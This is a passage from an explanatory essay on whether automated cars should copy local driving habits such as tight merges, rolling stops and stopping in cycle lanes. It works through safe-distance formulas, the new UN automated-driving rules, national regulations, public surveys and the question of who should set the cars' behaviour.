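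*d* = *uρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*u* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*² / (2*B*)

- *u* and *v* are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- *b* is the least braking the rear car will manage once it responds.
- *B* is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

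Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The front car might brake at 8 m/s². The table shows what happens when only *b* changes.

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance before it responds | 10.3 m | 10.3 m |
| Its braking distance | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
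| Front car's stopping distance (subtracted) | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe distance | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| The same distance in time | 2.0 s | 1.1 s |

A company could use 4 m/s² in one city and 6 m/s² in another, which would nearly halve the distance, and still truthfully say that its cars follow the same safety formula in both.

The choice has a similar effect on merging, because a merging car needs a safe distance both in front and behind. For a car five metres long at 20 m/s, the whole gap has to be about 4.3 seconds if *b* is 4 m/s² and 2.5 seconds if *b* is 6 m/s². These are close to the usual merging gaps in the two invented cities.

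A response time of 0.5 seconds suits a machine, but the driver behind is usually human. If she takes 1.5 seconds to respond, holds her speed until then and brakes at 6 m/s², the merging car needs a gap of 3.3 seconds. This gap varies little with speed, staying between 3.1 and 3.6 seconds from 18 to 108 km/h. A three-second minimum, like the one in the original merging example, is therefore roughly right but slightly short.

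Human drivers break this limit every day and rarely crash, because the car ahead seldom brakes at 8 m/s² without warning. The limit exists for the rare occasions when it does. But a stricter limit leaves a self-driving car stuck more often, so its makers can't choose the most cautious value for every term.

### Should the numbers vary by region?

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, on the assumptions behind formal safety models. It lists the kinds of behaviour that makers should treat as reasonably foreseeable in other road users, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but does not set values for them.

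*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) shows one way to set limits on road users' movements. It derives them for four scenarios from recordings of real traffic, choosing values that occurred at a credible and measurable rate. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes also specifying what people may reasonably expect from the automated car. A published minimum gap, for example, would give other drivers something definite to learn.

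There is a good case for letting some of a car's settings vary from city to city. A car in Strasbourg, for example, should assume that more pedestrians will step out on red than in Nagoya.

A problem arises when makers fit the braking values to how closely local drivers follow one another. Suppose drivers in some city stay half a second apart, which is 10 metres at 20 m/s. This gap is safe under the formula if *b* is 8.9 m/s², which is harder braking than the front car's 8 m/s² and near the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. With enough freedom over the parameters, a company can make almost any local habit count as safe.

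A car's brakes also don't improve when it crosses a border. If its makers assume it can brake at 6 m/s² but worn tyres allow only 4 m/s², it will follow at 22 metres and, in the example above, hit the car in front at about 44 km/h. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), by Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast, points out in discussing RSS that slopes, bends and road surfaces all change how well each car can brake. These differences justify adjusting the numbers for a steep or icy street, but not for a local driving culture.

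For the driver behind a merging car, *b* predicts how hard she will brake, but in the formula it also sets how hard the merging car is allowed to make her brake. If recordings show local drivers braking at 6 m/s² when someone cuts in, a car that uses this value may cut in closer than one that assumes 4 m/s², and later recordings will then contain more hard braking.

One remedy is to let local data change what the car expects from other people, but to set the same limit in every city on how hard it may make them brake. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, already sets such a limit for cars that change lanes automatically under a driver's supervision. The manoeuvre counts as critical if a vehicle approaching from behind would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to stay at least one second behind. When both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s,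 one second is a gap of 20 metres. RSS requires 38 metres for the human driver in the merging example, so a braking limit can't replace a safe distance, but a car could apply both.

### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, describe two parallel versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries outside that system, such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to write it into domestic law.

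Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although some press reports say it is. The notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Even then, it won't apply in a country that has objected or given notice that it doesn't intend to apply it yet.

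In the United States, the global version may never become law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that a country that can't incorporate the rules only has to explain why in writing. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. Its *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that any country may keep stricter rules.

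Both versions require an automated car to comply with traffic law and to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing and trials on real roads. Sidley also quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

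None of these duties includes a minimum gap or a braking rate. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. So it chooses between 4 and 6 m/s² and must defend the choice if an authority questions it.

The "competent and careful" standard is an injunctive norm, meaning it concerns how people should drive rather than how most people do. British law has long defined dangerous driving as driving far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. A company can't meet this standard just by showing that most drivers in a city enter two-second gaps. It would have to argue that a careful driver there would do so.

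### "National specificities"

Negotiators are also writing guidance on how to apply the rules. Its section on the competent and careful driver comes closest to addressing local habits. In May 2026 Britain proposed that a manufacturer should explain how it applies this standard, "accounting for national specificities". *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises the proposal. It reports that a July revision kept this phrase and also specified that manufacturers should select, process and interpret data about human drivers appropriately.

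The phrase "national specificities" could cover which side of the road people drive on, winter weather, or the habit of merging into short gaps, so a manufacturer could reasonably cite it to support some adaptation. But the wording on data is a reason not to copy whatever drivers do. Suppose a company records 100 merges in the two-second city, and in 40 of them the driver behind had to brake hard. A careful driver presumably wouldn't have made those 40, so the company should exclude them when it works out how careful drivers there merge.

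Another proposal, from the European Commission and listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have manufacturers test with a broad enough range of the real behaviour their cars will encounter. That supports learning to predict local drivers, whether or not the car imitates them. A proposal from WMG, the University of Warwick's engineering group, would mention traffic behaviour alongside traffic laws in the guidance on safety cases. WMG's reason was that the standard description of where a car can operate doesn't define traffic behaviour. If so, a company could list the same roads, speeds and weather for two cities where people merge very differently.

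A manufacturer whose car is approved in Germany can sell it in Japan without a second approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to the country that accepts the approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. German officials could therefore end up judging whether a manufacturer has understood careful driving in Tokyo.

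The guidance won't settle these questions firmly even when it is finished. Under one proposed clarification, it would neither add nor limit requirements, and nobody would have to follow its examples (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). The latest text dates from 13 November 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and a vote is possible in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

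### May a car make others slow down, and may it learn as it drives?

The new rules also cover unreasonable disruption of traffic. Britain proposed guidance to clarify that an automated car may still cause others to slow down. Otherwise, it could hardly join a busy road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the guidance as allowing normal interaction, such as joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting at a turn, even though other people have to adjust their speed.

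This supports both sides of the merging dispute a little. A car doesn't break the rule merely because the driver behind eases off to let it in, or because it waits cautiously to turn. The difficult cases include a car that holds up a slip road for ten minutes and one that makes somebody brake hard, and the guidance gives no number for either.

An adaptive car might also learn from each merge and adjust its gap by itself. It isn't clear that the UN rules forbid this outright. Sandhu and colleagues discuss it under the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but they describe it as an *assumption* that the software won't learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. In practice the assumption may have much the same effect as a ban, because a manufacturer can hardly prove the safety of behaviour that the car has yet to learn. The negotiators' list for the next phase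 of work, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes "software parameter adaptation", and their drafts are due by January 2029.

Cars can still adapt in at least two other ways. A company can gather data from its whole fleet, retrain the software, test it and release an update. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA accepted that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to the type approval. Alternatively, the car can measure the traffic around it and use a fixed rule, already assessed by the authority, to pick a gap that suits each street.

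### Europe, China, Britain and California

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They require manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to its occupants or to other road users. They also set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation 185 to this framework. Traffic codes remain national, so an EU-approved car still has to follow each country's road rules.

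GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* summarises China's method for testing whether a car follows the country's traffic code. The method has 12 core driving tasks and 398 criteria, and combines simulation, closed sites and public roads. It is based on the principle that automated cars should follow the same rules as human drivers in the country where they operate. Such a method can find a car that breaks the written rules, but it is less help with habits the code doesn't cover.

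Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines self-driving slightly more permissively. A vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally", and it travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This wording allows for occasional mistakes. It seems less likely to cover a habit that the company programmed, since a car set to drive at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone breaks the limit on every such street.

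The same Act requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough. The principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the statement in June 2025. If the final principles only repeat the phrase "careful and competent", manufacturers will have to work out, as they do under the UN rules, how a careful driver behaves where most drivers aren't careful.

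California puts more weight on how cars behave on the road. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which has to pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can restrict or suspend the company's permit, though the notice itself isn't a fine. The notices may also show which rules a fleet breaks repeatedly, which a few passengers' videos can't.

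California's permit rules have also required manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey the vehicle code except where breaking it makes occupants or other road users safer. That exception could excuse swerving over a solid line to avoid a cyclist, but it doesn't cover breaking the code to save time or match local custom.

At the federal level, NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance, with a proposed chapter on complying with the laws of several jurisdictions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the comment period will end in July 2027 at the earliest, so companies won't have the final version soon.

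### Three cases from the Law Commission

General duties offer limited help when a rule and good driving seem to conflict. In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public about three such situations.

The commissions first asked whether an automated car should ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerance that police already allow. Under police guidance, officers in a 30 mph zone normally begin to penalise drivers at 35 mph (10% plus 2 mph). The tolerance allows for inaccurate speedometers and human inattention, but a self-driving car measures its speed accurately. The extra 5 mph also matters a great deal to a pedestrian. If two cars brake equally hard from the same point, one travelling at 30 mph and the other at 35, the second is still doing 18 mph where the first stops.

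A car might have a better reason than local habit to exceed the speed limit briefly, such as to finish overtaking when it has become dangerous. That reason depends on an emergency and would be just as good in a city where nobody speeds.

The second case was mounting the pavement. Drivers do this to avoid a collision, to let an ambulance through or to squeeze past an oncoming vehicle in a narrow street. In England, an 1835 law makes driving on the pavement an offence. It seems right for a car to avoid a serious crash by using a stretch of pavement that it can see is empty. To let an ambulance through, the car should first look for a side road or a gap between parked cars, and go onto the pavement only at walking speed, if at all. Keeping traffic moving is a poor reason to use the pavement, because it saves drivers time by putting people on foot or in wheelchairs at risk.

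In the third case, a crowd keeps crossing in front of the car. The commissions asked whether the car could ever "edge through" pedestrians, putting anyone who didn't move at some risk of injury. Soni and Fox's slow vehicle relied on a threat of this kind, but a car can make its intention clear without one. At 1 metre per second, with a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², it stops within about 63 centimetres, so it can creep into free space and still stop for anyone who stays put. If the crowd doesn't part, the car should wait or turn back.

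### Judging one habit at a time

A company can put the same four questions to any local habit:

1. *Is it lawful?* The answer may require several rules at once. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a left turn, which can depend on the signals, the road markings and who has right of way. If the habit is clearly illegal, the car shouldn't copy it except in a situation covered by the fourth question.
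2. *Who bears the risk?* A habit that endangers people who gain nothing from it needs a stronger justification than one whose risks fall mainly on those who benefit.
3. *Does it stay within the safety limit?* The limit should be the same in every city, and it should allow for people the car may have failed to detect.
4. *Would refusing create a greater danger?* The company should compare the habit with the best lawful alternative, not with the clumsiest way of refusing.

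The fourth question is the easiest to abuse, because a company can call any delay dangerous. The company should have to show evidence of a risk to someone in particular, such as crash records from that junction.

#### Merging into two-second gaps

A tight merge is often lawful, but not if the gap is too short to merge safely. The driver behind bears much of the risk and gains nothing from this merge, although she may benefit from the same custom another day. A motorcyclist behind her also bears some of the risk, with far less protection.

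A two-second gap between vehicles doesn't meet the safety limit. At 20 m/s, the gap is 40 metres. The car takes up five metres and needs 22 in front, which leaves 13 for the driver behind. RSS requires 38 metres there, and even the one-second margin in Regulation 79 requires 20.

A car that refuses every two-second gap can also create danger, because it may stop at the end of the slip road while drivers behind it expect it to go. But local drivers get into these gaps because the driver in the lane slows down for them, and an automated car can merge the same way if it waits for her to start slowing. Suppose the car signals, matches the traffic at 20 m/s and moves alongside the gap. The driver behind the gap brakes gently at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds, which slows her to 17 m/s. The gap keeps growing, and about five seconds after she first braked it reaches roughly 52 metres, which is large enough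 under RSS.

This follows the RSS rule that right of way is given and not taken. The car accepts the local custom but completes the merge a few seconds later than a local driver would. But it needs about 100 metres of slip road to do this, and many older junctions have less. If the slip road is too short, the company should send the car by another route when traffic is heavy rather than lower the limit for that junction.

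#### Rolling through stop signs

The rolling stop fails on the first question because it is illegal. It also does badly on the second, because any pedestrian or cyclist the driver has not seen bears the risk and gains nothing.

Whether a rolling stop stays within the safety limit depends on what the car can see. The feature that Tesla recalled allowed rolling stops at up to 5.6 mph. At that speed, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in under two metres. That is short enough for a pedestrian the car has detected, but it may not be for one hidden behind a parked van. A complete stop gives the car more time to detect that pedestrian.

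The remaining reason to copy the habit would then be the danger of refusing. A driver behind who expects the car to roll may run into it when it stops, and Waymo's cars do get hit from behind at signs and lights. But if the car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², a complete stop takes only about 1.25 seconds longer than rolling through at 5.6 mph. The car can brake early and gently so that the driver behind sees it slowing, come to a full stop, and set off at once if the junction is clear. A three-second stop at an empty junction is a software fault that the company can correct without breaking the law.

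## Whose expectations count, and who may decide?

Before a company matches "the local norm", it has to say whose norm it means, because a habit can be lawful, stay within a safety limit and still suit some people in a city much better than others. For example, merging into two-second gaps is a custom among drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists in the same city had no part in making it and may have expectations of their own that drivers ignore.

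### A taxi in the cycle lane

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars began driving themselves in London with a human still in the driver's seat. Around the same time, the British cycling site road.cc reported a complaint from Christopher White, who runs San Francisco's bicycle coalition, that Waymos pull into cycle lanes "all the time" to pick up and drop off passengers. White said the companies call this normal practice and say that customers expect it. Waymo disputes that. It told road.cc that its cars take the safest action available and often circle the block or stop further down the street, but neither side gave figures.

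Suppose White is right about what customers expect. A passenger who gets out at the door saves a walk of perhaps 50 metres, and the drivers behind are pleased that the taxi isn't blocking their lane. But a cyclist has to stop or swing out into traffic, and may ride into an opening taxi door. At 18 km/h, a cyclist who takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about nine metres to stop.

Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, alleges in a lawsuit that a passenger opened the door of a Waymo stopped in a cycle lane, and that the impact threw her into a second Waymo also blocking the lane. She suffered a brain injury. Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxis Turn San Francisco Bike Lanes Into Drop-Off Zones* (2026) reports that her case was still open in June 2026 and that the city expects robotaxis to use loading zones instead of cycle lanes.

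Here two groups with different norms share one street. If taxis commonly stop in the lane, doing so is a descriptive norm among taxi drivers and their passengers, but cyclists have an injunctive norm against it. A company cannot determine which norm to follow from data about local behaviour alone.

London's rules only partly favour the cyclists. The Highway Code forbids drivers to enter a cycle lane with a solid white line during its hours of operation. But Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's main roads, lets black taxis and private hire vehicles enter cycle lanes on those roads to pick up and drop off passengers, according to Norwood Forum's *TfL Red Routes and bike lanes*. Other drivers risk a £160 fine. TaxiPoint, which covers the taxi trade, gives a good reason for letting taxis reach the kerb: drivers need it to put down a wheelchair ramp.

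That reason doesn't yet apply to robotaxis. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that the vehicles on trial can't take wheelchairs, and that the companies propose to run them without anyone on board to help older or disabled passengers. If these cars had the taxis' exemption, cyclists would bear the risk while the passengers who most need to be dropped at the kerb couldn't ride.

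It isn't clear that driverless cars would have this exemption. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the service Wayve and Uber started in September runs under private hire licences, which require a human driver. A car without a driver needs a separate government permit, and somebody will have to decide whether that permit includes the exemption.

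### Other people on the street

Disabled people don't all want the same thing from a car. A wheelchair user in a taxi needs it to stop at the kerb, but a blind pedestrian needs the crossing clear and can't see a driver give way with a wave or flashed headlights. A custom that depends on eye contact excludes blind people, even if it works well for everyone else. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), campaigners raise both safety and access, and say that driverless taxis divert attention from making public transport accessible. Every London taxi can already carry a wheelchair, according to Vital City's *Tokyo and London are Test-Driving Waymo. New York, Take Notes*, so replacing those taxis with robotaxis would leave some passengers worse off.

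Visitors may not know a custom exists until a car follows it. A tourist on foot in Pittsburgh can first learn of the Pittsburgh Left halfway across a side street. Residents who don't drive may know the customs well but benefit little from them. One San Francisco bus passenger, Arvin, told Mission Local (2025) that Waymos often block buses and that the city was prioritizing $20 rides over $2.75 ones.

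These groups overlap, and their members disagree with each other. Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* suggests that driverless taxis could free parking spaces for cycle lanes, so even a cycling charity sees something to gain. Many people both drive and cycle, so a company that wants to know what they find acceptable should ask them about both.

### The case for adapting

One argument for following local norms is that doing so respects local self-government. People in a city have worked out how to share its streets, and a company from elsewhere needs a good reason to replace their arrangement with its own. Engineers somewhere else chose the uniform standard, so it isn't neutral.

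Fairness is another reason to follow local norms. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that someone who benefits from other people's restraint in a shared scheme owes them the same restraint. If drivers in a city customarily slow down to let one another merge, a robotaxi that uses those gaps without ever letting anyone in takes advantage of everyone who follows the custom.

The problem with the first argument is that drivers' habits aren't decisions made by the community. Nobody in the two-second city voted for two-second gaps. When a council paints a solid line beside a cycle lane and drivers cross it anyway, a car that copies them violates the local government's decision, which the argument was meant to respect. Hart's argument is narrower than it first seems, because it binds only people who share in the benefit. A pedestrian who gains nothing from quick merging therefore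 has no duty to drivers to tolerate it.

Defenders of adaptation can answer that councils rarely regulate gaps, so custom is the best available evidence of what residents will tolerate. That seems right for habits whose risks fall on the people who practise them, but custom is poor evidence of what people will tolerate when they have no way to object.

### The case for one standard

The argument for uniformity starts with people's equal claim to protection from injury, whichever city they are in. Suppose a company's cars injure five people per 100 million merges in a city where they wait for long gaps, and ten in a city where they copy a local habit of taking short ones. The five additional people injured in the second city may include cyclists who had complained about the habit for years.

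A company that keeps one standard also avoids reinforcing bad driving habits, and a large fleet might even improve them. Residents may reasonably object that nobody asked a taxi company to change how they drive. That objection is stronger when the company brings in its own norms than when its cars follow a city rule that drivers ignore.

A better reply is that identical driving doesn't protect people equally. If drivers in the two-second city often hit cars that wait, a four-second rule could cause more injuries there than it prevents. Equal protection means the same limit on risk everywhere, and the car may have to drive differently in each city to stay within it.

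This reply justifies local differences that keep people at least as safe, but not habits whose only merit is that they are customary or save time.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Specialists see merit in both cases. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues contacted 35 experts on automated vehicles and interviewed 18 of them online. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry; seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. The experts answered open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and the researchers sorted their answers into 13 kinds of reason.

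Suryana and colleagues report that experts favoured adapting to culture and norms but warned against copying unsafe habits. This finding rests on two of the 18 experts, a social scientist in the Netherlands who supported adapting and an American safety consultant who supported keeping to the law. The questions didn't mention culture, so we can infer little about the views of the other 16 from their silence.

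The consultant also thought that a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even if that meant departing from the posted limit, when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous.

The experts also watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbade overtaking, the opposite lane was empty and the passenger had a meeting to get to. Only one expert, a specialist in the law, said the car *should* stay behind. At least six thought it should cross the lines and overtake. Some reasoned that a car following closely makes a cyclist uncomfortable. That is plausible, but the car could also drop back. The researchers had recruited people for their knowledge of automated vehicles, so the experts discussed the cyclist's wishes only as they imagined them.

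### What the Moral Machine measured

Public surveys reach far more people. The largest is the Moral Machine, an online game whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Players saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, social status and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. People in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million choices.

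The researchers then compared 130 countries by how much each feature swayed their players. The countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. Players in all three tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The clusters differed mainly in how strong these preferences were. The preference for the young, for example, was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were also more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

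None of this measures driving norms, because the game contains no merging or honking and players chose between deaths that were certain. Crashes that injure anyone are rare, but a car on a busy street has to decide how much room to leave people many times per mile. The players were also volunteers, mostly young men, so the results don't represent their countries.

The format also didn't let players ask the car to ignore age and sex. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people that option in a study published in 2020, most chose equal treatment.

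Even if a better survey solved all these problems, it would still be a mistake to turn the majority's answer directly into machine behaviour. Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents whether robotaxis may stop in cycle lanes, and 90% of the 900 who never cycle say yes, but only 10% of the 100 who do. Overall, 82% are in favour, although nearly everyone who would bear the risk is against. A head count gives a passenger's wish to avoid a short walk as much weight as a cyclist's safety. Researchers who show residents videos of a car's merges should therefore report the answers of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians separately.

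Some questions shouldn't be put to a vote. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out using personal features such as age or sex to choose between victims of an unavoidable accident. The same principle counts against lowering a person's protection because of local opinion about people like her. Otherwise, a visitor from Strasbourg who crossed on red in another country could be in more danger than at home just because people there disapprove of it more strongly.

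### What people in Bristol wanted

In *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, the British researchers Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) asked about more ordinary driving. In 2018 they held eight focus groups with 65 people who lived or worked around Bristol. They also analysed 195 comments from online debates, most of them by people who had already taken part in the project.

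Participants expected automated cars to follow the Highway Code, including 20 mph limits. Several cyclists looked forward to this because they expected the cars to drive differently from local drivers. The Code tells drivers to leave a cyclist as much room as they would leave a car, and one cyclist wished that drivers did. A man who had cycled in Bristol since 1975 said he had survived by assuming that every driver would do something unpredictable or dangerous.

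Participants didn't all want the same rule. One man thought a closer pass might be acceptable if the car slowed down. Another participant asked how anyone could be sure that programmers knew the safest position for a cyclist, since police officers had told cyclists to keep out of the middle of the road. On who should decide, one person wanted "standardised, national rules", and another didn't trust car companies to choose whom a car should protect in a crash.

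The researchers prompted the discussions with pictures from the Highway Code, which probably encouraged people to answer in terms of the Code. The groups were also better educated than the British public and skewed towards middle-aged white people. A national survey that Ricci and colleagues cite suggests that opinion on safety was divided, with 35% of people in England mentioning safety as an advantage of driverless cars in general and 47% mentioning some safety-related disadvantage. Neither the discussions nor the survey can show what people want now that they may meet these cars on their own streets.

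### Who could decide

Somebody has to turn these expectations into settings, and each candidate knows some things and overlooks some people.

| | What it knows best | Whom it answers to | Whom it may leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | What its cars can do, and the near misses they record | Owners, customers and regulators | People who meet the cars but never ride in them |
| Passenger | How much of a hurry she is in | Hardly anyone | Everyone outside the car |
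| City | Its junctions, kerbs and complaints | Local voters | Visitors, commuters and children |
| National regulator | Crashes and safety evidence from many cities | Ministers, legislators and courts | Small groups on particular streets |
| International body | Engineering, and how rules work across borders | Member governments | Anyone whose government doesn't speak for them |

*Companies* make most of these choices today because the law leaves so much open. They have the best data and can change a setting within weeks. But their customers are the passengers, and if White's account is accurate, that is how passengers came to take priority over cyclists. Waymo's policy research manager, writing for Streetsblog USA (2026), argued that cities should manage kerb space with clear rules. The same article said that Waymo lets no more than one of its cars wait on each side of a block, but the company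 set this limit itself and can drop it.

Passengers are poorly placed to decide how assertively a car drives, because other people bear much of the risk. Passengers can reasonably choose the route or a slower ride.

Cities can decide with a short rule whether robotaxis may stop in cycle lanes. Portland, Oregon, forbids them to pick up or drop off passengers in a vehicle or bicycle lane, according to BikePortland (2026). Planning Magazine reports that kerb rules determine where robotaxis may stop in Tempe, Arizona. Geofencing, which draws virtual boundaries on the car's map, can keep them out of other places.

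A city's elected officials can also leave out its residents. In April 2025 San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, decided to let Waymo onto Market Street. The city had closed the street to private cars after decades of public debate, but Lurie made his decision without the people who had spent years on the closure. Streetsblog California's *Advocates Denounce Mayor Lurie’s Decision to Allow Waymo on Market Street* (2025) reports that a transit group called the decision undemocratic and a cycling group objected to the lack of process.

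London has less control than Portland. The national government permits tests there without the agreement of Transport for London (TfL). It will also issue the permits for driverless services, but only with TfL's consent for each one. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the licensing power moved to TfL. Accepting or refusing a whole service gives TfL little control over where a car may stop, although its promised guidance could spell out what it expects. Local control can also be slow. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) attributes the delay partly to infighting at TfL and a power struggle in City Hall, and partly to technical problems.

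*National regulators* can compare cities and take unsafe cars off the road everywhere at once. In the United States, though, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while states and cities regulate how people drive them. How a self-driving car drives is part of its design, so federal, state and city governments all have a plausible claim to decide how it merges.

*International bodies* could offer a common framework. In 2021 the transport consultant Nick Reed and colleagues proposed that governments agree on "ethical goal functions" for automated cars, according to European Scientist. Such a function scores possible outcomes, and the car picks the best-scoring action within fixed boundaries. The public would be consulted first, including on cases such as mounting the kerb or speeding to avoid a collision. A body such as the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety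 would build the framework with national transport departments, and governments could revise it as public goals changed. Manufacturers would keep some freedom to give their cars a distinct style.

This would make public the trade-offs that companies now settle privately. But a goal function needs numbers, such as how many seconds of delay justify a given risk to a cyclist. Suppose consultations produce a figure of ten seconds in one country and 30 in another. If the forum picks 20, it imposes a foreign standard on both. If each country keeps its own figure, cyclists in one get less protection than in the other. Someone still has to choose between these options, though consultation can make public who chose and why.

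It makes sense to divide the decision according to who bears the consequences. National regulators, working through international agreements where they can, should set a limit on risk to life that no company, passenger or city may relax. A city should be free to ask for more caution, such as outside schools, and to decide where cars stop and wait, but it should first consult the pedestrians and cyclists on those streets as well as the drivers. Companies can propose settings within these rules, but they should publish them in terms residents can check, such as the shortest gap the car will enter and how much room it leaves a bicycle.

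Elections and consultations will still miss some people, such as tourists, children and blind pedestrians from the next borough. They need a way to challenge how a car behaves without having to be customers or local voters. A public complaints office could provide this if companies had to hand over the car's recording of the encounter and explain why the car drove as it did.
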